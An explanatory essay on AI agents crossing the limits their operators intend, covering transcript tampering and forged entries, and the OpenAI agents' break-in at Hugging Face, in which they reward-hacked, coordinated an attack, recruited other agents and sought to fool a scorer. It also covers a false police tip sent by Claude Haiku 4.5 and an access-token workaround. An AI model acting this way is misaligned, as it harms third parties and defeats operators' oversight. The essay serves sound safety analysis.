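# Why AI agents act outside their intended boundaries, and why their logs may not show it

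## What is an AI agent's boundary, and what records its actions?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by acting on a computer. It runs commands, edits files and opens web pages, using the result of each action to choose the next. Developers use agents to write and test software, and AI companies also run them in training and in evaluations, which test what a model can do. The operator, the person or organisation that sets an agent to work, intends it to stay within certain limits. Agents sometimes go past those limits. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators of such incidents may find that the records of what happened are incomplete or wrong.

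Explaining either failure takes some groundwork: how an agent works, what its limits consist of, and who writes down what it does.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own has no effect on a computer. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, describe it as a function from a sequence of tokens (fragments of text) to a probability for each possible next token, with no lasting state and no notion of an action. An ordinary program around the model, the harness, turns its text into action. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

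1. The harness puts together a prompt, which is all the text the model will see: general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request.
2. The model generates output from the prompt. It may reason in text first, and that text is its chain of thought.
3. The output ends either in a message to the user or in a tool call, a request to do one thing, such as run a particular command.
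4. If the model has produced a tool call, the harness carries it out and appends the result to the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a message instead of another tool call. That message is the final report.

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before writing its final report, and its main output is often the changed code rather than the report. As a job goes on, the prompt grows towards the model's maximum input length. Codex then replaces the prompt with a shorter version, so late in a long job the model works from a condensed account of its earlier actions.

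The prompt also describes the model's limits. Codex inserts a message that describes the sandbox (the isolated environment in which commands run), lists the folders the agent may write to, and explains when the agent should ask the user for approval. This description is separate from the sandbox itself. According to Bolin, the sandbox covers only the command tool that comes with Codex, and tools that the user adds from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

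### Four kinds of boundary

Operators limit an agent by giving it instructions, restricting its access, and isolating the machine it runs on. They leave many other limits unset because it does not occur to them that an agent would need to be told.

A written instruction, such as "stay in this folder" or "do not publish anything", is text in the prompt or in a file that the harness loads into the prompt. It works to the extent that the model follows it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* groups system prompts with training because both "shape only what the agent tends to do" without changing what it can do.

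A permission is a grant of access that software checks at the moment of use. Read-only access to a database is a permission, and so is a user's click on "allow" when the harness requests approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to require the user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that on most plans an automated check would take over, allowing safe actions and blocking risky ones. A second model does the checking, so a model can grant a permission as well as a person.

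A technical barrier does not depend on anyone's judgement when the agent acts. If a virtual machine contains only one of the user's folders, the agent cannot open the others unless the virtual machine has a flaw. Anthropic gives the example of credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. If they never enter the sandbox, nobody can steal them from it, whether the attempt starts with a careless user, an outside attacker or the model. Permissions and barriers do overlap. Anthropic's engineers had thought of their list of approved internet addresses as a filter on destinations, but later concluded that it was better to think of it as granting every function available at those addresses.

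The last kind of boundary is the unstated expectation. Anthropic's engineers write that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes around "restrictions nobody thought to write down". Such limits are particularly hard for software to enforce. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a security monitor for agents, explains that whether an action is authorised often depends on an intent that the monitor cannot specify in advance. A monitor that must allow or refuse an action immediately will therefore sometimes refuse legitimate work and sometimes allow an attack, and tuning it to reduce one error increases the other.

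These limits can differ widely even in an ordinary programming task. Programmers keep separate lines of work in branches, which can exist both on a developer's own machine and on a server that the whole team shares. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. It had the access to do this, and the instruction covered old branches without saying where, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

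From here on, "boundary" means the limit of what the operator intends the agent to do, whether the operator wrote it down, enforced it with software or merely assumed it. By this definition, the agent in the example probably crossed a boundary, because it went beyond what the user had in mind. No rule or barrier stood in its way, since the server would have accepted the deletion and the wording of the request arguably covered it.

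Anthropic settles such cases by treating everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This seems right for deletions that nobody can undo, but it is harder to apply to every action, because people give jobs to agents so that they don't have to spell out every step. A checker also needs the user's messages as well as the agent's actions. When Anthropic tried a version that was given the agent's tool calls without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

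### Who writes which record

A single run can leave six kinds of record, with different authors.

| Record | Who or what writes it | Where it usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The model | In the transcript, sometimes only as a summary |
| Final report | The model | On the user's screen and in the transcript |
| Files inside the sandbox | The agent's tool calls and the programs they start | In the sandbox |
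| Transcript | The harness | On the user's machine or the provider's servers |
| System logs | The operating system, network equipment or monitoring software | On the machine or a separate log server |
| Logs of outside services | The service that the agent contacts | With whoever runs that service |

Suppose a developer asks an agent to install a software package and run the project's tests with it. The agent makes one tool call to install the package and another to run the tests, then reports back.

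The chain of thought may contain the reason for each step, such as that the project needs this package, that this version looks compatible, or that the tests should run afterwards. It is the only one of the six records likely to contain reasons. It includes only what the model put into words, and a plan to install a package is not evidence that the installation worked. The developer may also be unable to read it in full. Codex receives the reasoning as a summary plus an encrypted version, which Bolin says OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

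In its final report, the agent might write only that the package was installed and all tests pass. That leaves out the commands it ran, any failed attempts and any change it made to get the tests to pass. The report may also be false. Li and colleagues point out that an agent can claim to have run a command it never ran, a case no operating system has had to deal with.

Inside the sandbox, the developer would find the package and perhaps a file of test results. These files show only the final state, so if the agent edited a test and then changed it back, the test file would look untouched. Some sandboxes are also deleted when the session ends, along with their files.

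The transcript shows the sequence of actions much better. It holds both commands and the text each returned, so a reader can compare the claim that the tests passed with the test program's output. But it records the whole installation as one entry. The installer may have started other programs, written hundreds of files and opened network connections, and the transcript shows none of this unless the installer printed it. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system for controlling coding agents, therefore works below the tool call, examining system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the core of the operating system. It does so because a tool call that looks harmless can contain a harmful operation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, draws the general rule that where a check is placed determines which operations it can detect. The same rule applies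 to where actions are recorded.

If the right system logs are switched on, they can supply some of what the transcript lacks, such as which programs started, which files changed, and which addresses the machine contacted. But they don't record the agent's task, so an entry for a network connection does not include the request that led to it. On a developer's own machine, the entry may not even distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's, because the agent runs under the developer's account with its full permissions.

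The last record is the log of the server that supplied the package, which should contain the download, its time and the credential that the agent used. Companies often keep an internal copy of public package collections and direct their machines to it, as OpenAI did in its research environment. The public package site then receives at most a request from the internal server. Many of OpenAI's workloads also shared one credential for the internal server, so a log entry under that credential could have come from any of them. To identify which agent fetched a package, an investigator would have to match the entry against another record.

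None of the six records includes what the developer expected but did not write down. The closest is the prompt in the transcript, which contains the request. In the case of the old branches, the server's log would show a valid deletion by an account with permission to delete. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that redirects an agent, creates a similar problem. Anthropic observes that once the agent has sent the data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. Even when the record of actions is complete and accurate, someone has to compare it with what the operator meant to tell whether any action crossed a boundary.

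### The reference monitor

An old standard in computer security for judging whether a control deserves trust comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The study was written for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It treats a malicious user who has legitimate access and can run their own programs as a greater concern than outsiders. Keeping outsiders off the machine does not stop such a user, so the operating system has to control what each program does while it runs.

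The study's answer was the reference monitor. It divides the system into subjects, such as users and the programs that run for them, and objects, such as files, devices and other programs. A table lists what each subject may do to each object: read it, write to it, execute it. Whenever a subject tries to use an object, the monitor looks up the entry and allows or refuses. Anderson attached three requirements to whatever component does the checking:

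- The system must invoke it on every access. If some group of programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that its subjects can alter is worth nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for saying that it works in all cases.

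Commercial systems of the time failed. On one Honeywell machine, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but not while the operating system was acting on the program's behalf. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor because, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too big to verify.

Li and colleagues applied the three requirements to current defences for agents. Rules in a prompt fail all three. The model may not follow them, text from web pages and files in the same input can override them, and their effect depends on a neural network that nobody can check exhaustively. Controls outside the model do better, and a sandbox can meet all three requirements, at least for the routes it covers.

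A reference monitor still cannot enforce an expectation that nobody wrote down, because it enforces only the entries in its table. *AgentBouncer* sends requests that its fixed rules do not cover to a language model, which judges whether each is necessary and safe. This probably catches actions that no fixed rule would have caught, but nobody can fully verify the language model, and Anderson's 1972 design called for a small, testable component in that role. Li and colleagues therefore give monitors of this sort only partial credit on that requirement. The 1972 design also assumed that the system could positively identify every user at all times, which it cannot do when many agents share a credential.

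Anderson wrote the requirement about tampering for the component that does the checking, but the same reasoning applies to records. If an agent can edit its own transcript, a missing entry could mean either that the action never took place or that the agent removed the entry, and a reader can't tell which from the transcript alone. The reader can then trust anything in the transcript only about as much as the final report. This holds even if the agent never edits the file, because the reader cannot know that.

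Operating systems avoid the problem by having the kernel, their protected core, write the audit trail. Agent transcripts often lack that separation. Li and colleagues tested three command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, with permission prompts switched off. Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own transcripts. Gemini CLI did not, but only because of an unrelated filter on how it composes commands. When the researchers added a correctly formatted forged entry to a saved session and resumed it, all three programs loaded the entry as a message from the user in all eight runs of each. The experiments cover particular versions of three products with one underlying model. They show that agents can rewrite their transcripts, but not that agents do so of their own accord.

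Developers can choose where to store the transcript. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, on the company's hosted service for long-running agents, reports that the engineers first kept the harness, sandbox and session log in a single container, and lost the log whenever the container failed. The harness now adds each event to an append-only log stored outside both the harness and the sandbox. Anthropic presents the change mainly as a way to improve reliability, but it should also prevent commands that the agent runs in the sandbox from accessing the log. Other designs make a log tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected. With either measure, the log still contains only information that passed through the harness, which in the package example was one command and its text output.

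## Why do agents step outside a boundary to finish a task?

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident offers unusually full evidence on this question because it involved hundreds of agents and outside researchers could read their chains of thought. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents left for one another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for catastrophic risks, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which contracted him to METR for the project. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day. When either report says that an agent believed or wanted something,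 the evidence is mostly text in a chain of thought.

### From a missing file to Hugging Face

The first messages between agents appeared during training. According to OpenAI, on May 8, 2026, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to complete it and eventually attacked the internal server that supplied software packages, hoping to reach the internet through it. The attack failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database it could not reach. It reasoned that some other agent might have the database, so it left a note on the server asking for it. By May 13, more agents were finding such notes and adding their own. The shared credential that let them install packages also let them write to the server, so they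 did not need to break anything to leave notes.

On May 26, agents in training reached the internet through the server. On June 26, agents in an evaluation gained administrator rights on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue, and the agents' traffic brought the server down on July 4. OpenAI then moved to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the messages. It blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

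In one of these, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", secret data that proves the break-in. The instructions prohibited any other method. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks without the safeguards that surround its products. Some had budgets that allowed them to run for days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack were instances of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

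OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but on July 8 some agents began communicating through the new server. That night, one of them set up what became the main message board. It had concluded that its task was impossible because the flaw it had to use could not reveal anything, and it had noticed other agents using the same server. It posted a request for ideas, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

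On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release private data, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands there. In under 13 hours, agents went from controlling a single process to having administrator access across several groups of servers. About 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

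Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 19, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to the ExploitGym agents. The following day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials when it responded to the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on July 21.

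### What training had rewarded

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades the attempts, and the training procedure makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. Sometimes an attempt earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Because the procedure depends only on the scores, it reinforces that behavior just as it would reinforce an honest solution.

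OpenAI found cases of this in the training of the models involved. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not look inside. It got into the environment that held the original, copied it and handed in the copy, which earned a reward. Another agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a particular "updated" time. The interface had no way to set the time, so the agent explored its surroundings, gained administrator rights over the machine and changed the time from there. OpenAI reports that the model also received a reward in cases like this.

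The social media task is harder to judge, because the agent delivered what the instruction asked for. A scorer that checked the time on the post would have marked it correct, and some users would call the agent resourceful. OpenAI concedes that finding hidden shortcuts can be the desired behaviour, which makes it hard to decide which shortcuts to discourage in training. It also cannot guarantee that every training task is solvable in the intended way, since at this scale some tools will be broken or misconfigured. When a tool is broken, the model can learn that working around the setup is rewarded.

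When OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from training, it found that cheating had increased over the runs that led to the incident. Out-of-bounds probing of the environment also increased during one of the runs that produced the internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model in the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were available, so the agents that rebuilt the board in July had a precedent for it from training.

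This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation within one company's training runs. A proper test would train a second copy of the model without those rewards and compare the two models' behaviour. The outside investigators could not run such a test because their remit excluded how training produced the behaviour, and they had no access to the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. Willison (2026), commenting on OpenAI's public timeline in early August, suspected that training with automatic rewards was the key to what went wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to examine training data after serious incidents, which is how one would find out whether the rewards were responsible.

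METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several major developers acted against their users' intentions, so a mistake specific to OpenAI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A weakness in reinforcement learning itself, which all the major developers use, could explain both the behavior at OpenAI and the earlier incidents.

The July attack also took place in an evaluation, where a score measures the model without changing it, so passing ExploitGym would not have reinforced anything. If the explanation from training is right, the agents carried over habits that training had rewarded.

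### Tasks with no permitted solution

No model had produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), despite many attempts. Yet OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198.

Together the two figures show how much more often an unsolved task came up. Let D be the number of tasks that agents discussed. The share of unsolved tasks discussed is 0.93D ÷ 198, and the share of solved tasks discussed is 0.07D ÷ 700. Dividing one by the other removes D:

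(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The published 93% is presumably rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51. Even if all 198 unsolved tasks came up, D would be at most about 213, so only about 15 of the 700 solved tasks could have come up.

The ratio is based on counts of tasks, so it doesn't directly measure how individual agents behaved. Agents with unsolvable tasks also keep working longer, which gives them more time to find the board and must account for some of the factor of 47.

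The share of tasks that went unsolved can also differ from the share that are impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, which is more than OpenAI's 22%. The gap may be because OpenAI's version of the test accepted a correct flag without checking how the agent had obtained it, so some tasks with no intended solution may have counted as solved.

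Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) took the 93% figure as a sign that the agents were highly motivated to solve the hardest tasks. They may have been, in some sense, but the figure also fits a simpler explanation, that agents able to finish by the permitted route did so and had no reason to look for another.

### A simple choice model

This could work without any change in what the agent values. For example, suppose the agent gains 1 from finishing the task and loses 0.05 from crossing a boundary, whether or not it finishes. Let p be the probability that the permitted route succeeds and q the probability that the forbidden one does. The expected value of staying inside the boundary is then p, and the expected value of crossing it is q − 0.05.

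If p is 0.6 and q is 0.3, staying is worth 0.6 and crossing is worth 0.25, so the agent stays. If the permitted route cannot succeed, p is 0 and staying is worth nothing. Crossing is still worth 0.25, so the agent crosses. With q at 0.3, the agent crosses whenever p is below 0.25.

An agent does not know at the start whether its task is possible and has to infer this from its failures. Suppose 22% of tasks are impossible, and on the others each permitted attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, independently of earlier attempts. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the task is impossible after k failures is 0.22 ÷ (0.22 + 0.78 × 0.4^k). The chance that the next permitted attempt works is 0.6 times the probability that the task is possible.

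| Failed attempts | Probability that the task is impossible | Value of another permitted attempt | Value of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that looks only one attempt ahead stays inside the boundary at first, then crosses it after failing twice. A test that stopped after one attempt would not have revealed this behavior.

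The model also gives a rough estimate of what would keep such an agent inside the boundary. On an impossible task, the expected penalty for crossing has to reach 0.3. If the agent is penalized only when someone catches it, and that happens one time in ten, the penalty has to be 3, or three times the value of finishing. Rewarding an honest report that the task cannot be done may take a smaller incentive. Any credit above 0.25 makes reporting better than crossing, and if the credit is below 0.6, the agent still does better to attempt a task it has a 0.6 chance of finishing. In ExploitGym, only a flag counted as success, so an agent that correctly reported an impossible task would have scored no better than one that failed.

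The numbers are invented, and the model omits a good deal. It treats crossing a boundary as a drawback to weigh against the benefits, whereas an agent that had learned a firm prohibition would not cross at any value of q. It assumes that the agent estimates p and q correctly. It includes harm to Hugging Face only if the agent counts it as a drawback. An agent also doesn't need to do this calculation, since training could produce the same behaviour as a habit. Most importantly for this incident, the model includes only one agent, whose only goal is to finish its own task.

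### Persistence

OpenAI had trained the internal research model to be highly persistent, because an agent that gives up easily is not much use on long tasks. It reports that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task and often turned to out-of-bounds methods as time went on. OpenAI ran the agents with various amounts of reasoning effort, some far beyond what its products allow. It says an agent's chance of taking part in the message board could rise with both the difficulty of the task and the number of tokens the agent spent on reasoning.

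An agent that reasons for longer may break rules more often without becoming more willing to break them. Under the choice model, more time means more failures, which give the agent better grounds to believe that the permitted route is closed. The agent also has more time to come across the board. Suppose it has a 1% chance of doing so in any hour. The chance that it has found the board is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, after 10 hours and about 63% after 100 hours, even though its inclination to cheat hasn't changed.

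OpenAI's chart of participation against reasoning effort does not distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require comparing how often agents on similar tasks crossed a boundary per hour of work. Under any of the explanations, a developer who lengthens an agent's runs should expect more crossings, even if the model stays the same.

### Recruitment by other agents

Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents ever used the message board, but almost all of those that did came to take part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined. The share taking part had been about 20% until one agent confirmed that it could extract files from Hugging Face.

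Some agents spent much of their effort organising others. One, which had an unusually large budget, took over notes from the agent that had founded the board. It sent out hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. It also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to run experiments likely to ruin their own tasks. One recruit agreed, then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the recruit's task was already lost and that the results would "save hundreds". The recruit seems to have gone ahead.

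In the samples that the investigators checked, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task, and agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and did not join in, but ethical objections rarely changed what agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

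In one case, an agent with access to an email account considered writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset. It asked the board for consent and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). It had treated the other agents as an authority that could forbid an action and presumably also permit one.

OpenAI traces this deference to training. On some tasks it gives its models a tool for delegating work to other agents and exchanging information with them, and cooperating this way helps them succeed. OpenAI believes the habit of cooperating spread to settings where the tool was switched off. Agents would leave notes in a shared place, perhaps as a memory aid, and agents that found the notes would infer that others were present. In one of the training runs behind the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised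 communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

It is harder to say how much the agents persuaded one another. Most of those on the board were there because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so they are a biased sample. Most were also copies of one model, and copies facing similar problems may reach the same decision without any persuasion. The jump from 20% to over 90% followed a technical discovery, which would have drawn in agents that cared only about their chances of success. In the choice model, the news raised q. The recruits that hesitated and then gave up their own tasks are better evidence of influence, because the news did not improve their own chances of success.

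### Were they after answers or the scorer?

The two investigations differ on why the agents wanted to get into Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks, which they inferred Hugging Face might host. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

Within hours of the board's founding, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the correct one for any task. But they had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and inferred from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. They spent the following days looking for ways to make a cheat pass this inspection, including ways to alter the transcripts. OpenAI had never set up such an inspection, so any of these agents could have passed by submitting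 the flag.

The investigators also had an AI agent classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive found in the chain of thought | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
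| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The classifier labeled each agent with one primary motive, which was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. Nobody checked these labels in detail, and the investigators warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. A record of someone else's attempt might contain a solution, but it might also show how the scorer had treated that attempt.

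The scorer explanation seems better for July, because it accounts for agents that kept searching for days after they had the correct flag. OpenAI's explanation fits the earlier case in May, when an agent was simply looking for material and searched Hugging Face for a file missing from its task. In both explanations, the agents were trying to get a pass, either by finding solutions or by learning about the scorer.

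The difference matters for prevention. Keeping the answers out of reach would not have stopped agents that already had them. If Wijk and colleagues are right, expecting a check also led the agents to commit a larger breach. If the agents had known that nobody would look at their methods, most would presumably have submitted their flags and stopped. But they expected a strict check on a task they could not pass honestly, so they had nothing to lose in the evaluation by trying to defeat the check.

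### Does the evidence need any drive beyond finishing the task?

An AI system with no interest in power might still break into servers, collect credentials and create administrator accounts. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro explained why in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). If a system chooses its actions by how well they serve a goal, it has reason to acquire money, computing power and access to other systems, because these help with almost any goal. It also has reason to stay in operation, because it can't achieve anything once it is switched off. Systems with very different goals should therefore tend to acquire resources and protect themselves unless their designers counteract the tendency. Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot that, without precautions, would resist being switched off and break into other machines to play better chess. Later writers call this argument instrumental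 convergence.

Much of what the agents did fits the argument that they sought access in order to pass. Two-thirds of the agents in the motive table wanted infrastructure or credentials, and some wrote that general capabilities would be useful to the group. There is only weak evidence for the rival explanation that the agents sought access for its own sake.

The factor of 47 is evidence against the idea that the agents valued access in itself. If they had, they would have wanted it whether or not their tasks were solvable, but almost none of the solvable tasks came up on the board. Time may explain part of this, since an agent's run ends when it submits its solution, but an agent that wanted to keep running could have held its solution back. The main organiser also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found no link to the ExploitGym targets, although its transcript ends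 soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

It is harder to explain why some agents ruined their own runs to help the others. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who was struck by this "rational sacrifice" for the greater good. Self-sacrifice is the opposite of the self-protection that Omohundro predicted, at least for a system whose goal is to finish its own task. Some of these agents had concluded that their own chances were already close to zero, so they had little to lose. That explains why they did not refuse, but to explain why they helped, one has to suppose either that they cared about other agents' success or that they had come to treat beating ExploitGym as a joint task.

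Explaining the evidence seems to require a disposition to help other agents, in addition to each agent's pursuit of its own task. This disposition most likely arose because OpenAI had deliberately trained the internal model to collaborate. The incident can be explained without assuming that the agents wanted to survive or hold power.

This is only somewhat reassuring, because Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whatever the agents' motive. Mother Jones also quotes Cotra, who wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That judgement does not depend on the agents wanting power for its own sake.

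The agents could also have had a drive for power that didn't show, because for most of those five days an agent that wanted access for its own sake would have behaved the same as one that wanted it for a task. They would differ once the task was finished. An experiment could test for this by giving agents a task they can complete early, letting them keep running, and leaving a route to further access open to see which of them use it. Wijk and colleagues could not run such an experiment on the model chiefly responsible, and the scope they had agreed with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have gone further under other circumstances.

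## Why do agents misread the limits they are given?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face often acknowledged in their chains of thought that they were out of bounds. But agents in several other 2026 incidents crossed a limit without intending to. In one case, nobody had told the agent about the limit. In others, the agent had internet access but read in its prompt that it had none. An agent can also break a clear rule because the rest of a long prompt outweighs it.

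### A limit nobody stated

On July 18, 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), its task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was about a homicide and had a tip form. The agent wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street mentioned on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page had not described a suspect. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

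The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's description of the instructions, which barred the agent from opening or logging in to accounts, buying things, giving personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but did not bar it from sending forms. The agent seems to have kept to this list. It left the optional name and contact fields blank, and the form required no account or payment. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the agent was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though the company says further analysis may change its view. This interpretation is plausible, because an agent asked to invent a task for a page with a tip form will naturally invent a tip.

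The ban on destructive submissions might have covered this case, since a false tip can waste detectives' time and hurt a grieving family, which some people would call destructive. But in computing, "destructive" usually means deleting or overwriting data, and a tip only adds a message to a queue. Whoever wrote the list was probably thinking of damage to a website or its data, but the harm here would have come from people believing the message.

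The list may be only partly to blame. A temporary worker with the same instructions would almost certainly have skipped the page, since most people know not to send the police invented evidence, and developers do train models to respect such limits without a rule for each. But an operator who relies on the model's judgement for everything outside the list needs that judgement to be good on every page the agent might open, and these pages were random.

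### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

The alternative is to list what the agent may do and forbid everything else. If Haiku 4.5 had been allowed only to read pages, follow links and use search boxes, the tip would have been forbidden even though nobody had thought of police websites. But the operator would also have lost every example task that involved a booking, an enquiry or a contact form, and such tasks were presumably part of the purpose of the process.

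For example, suppose an agent would take 1,000 actions, and 50 of them, including 5 harmful ones, are of a kind that whoever wrote the list did not consider. With a forbidden list, all 50 go ahead. With a permitted list, the agent stops at all 50 and gives up 45 harmless actions. The permitted list is better if one harmful action is worse than 45 ÷ 5 = 9 needless stops. The choice is easy when the harm is a false murder tip, but less easy for a programmer whose agent might, at worst, leave a messy file behind.

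Operators are also likely to underestimate the harm that a forbidden list allows. They notice needless stops immediately because the work halts, but a harmful action may go unnoticed, as the tip did for more than two months.

Anthropic has moved towards permitted lists for network access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. The company also asks outside testers to give agents in cybersecurity evaluations no connection except to the model itself, unless a test needs more. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that after the tip, Anthropic turned off internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. While access is off, tests cannot send another false tip, but Anthropic also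 cannot test how its agents behave on live websites.

A prohibition can also fail to cover what an agent does because the agent avoids the prohibited act. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Search Engine Journal recounts one of these cases, in which the model Mythos 5 was working for an Anthropic researcher and learned that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor an access token. The model used a token to query the agency's database without paying. A rule against purchases would not have prevented this, because the model bought nothing.

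An explicit limit also doesn't help if the agent misjudges where it lies. In another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several forms because it expected one more confirmation page. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or it accidentally closed the copy. A harness that blocked submission would have been more reliable than an instruction that required the agent to recognise the last step.

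### When other context outweighs an instruction

Late in a long run, most of an agent's prompt is a record of its own activity. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cybersecurity tests in which its models had attacked real systems. One experiment in the assessment measured how quickly an agent's record of its own activity can outweigh a rule.

The experiment used the transcript of a run in which Mythos 5 attacked systems outside its exercise. The researchers restarted the model from points close to its harmful actions and inserted a message from the user. The message said that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope, and told the model not to interact with anything else. They varied how many turns the model took between this reminder and the next action.

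| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in two of the other incidents. The turns after the reminder seem to come from the original run, which had no reminder. If so, the model was reading a transcript in which it had apparently received the instruction and ignored it up to three times. In a live run, nine agents in ten would have stopped at once and never produced those turns, so the experiment probably doesn't show that the model forgets a rule within three turns.

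The 40% therefore describes an agent that has already carried on despite the rule. The figure is still worrying, because one lapse seems to make the next more likely. The experiment does not show how well a rule given at the start of a task would work. The agent would have that rule before the attack began, but the rule would be hundreds of turns back by the time it mattered.

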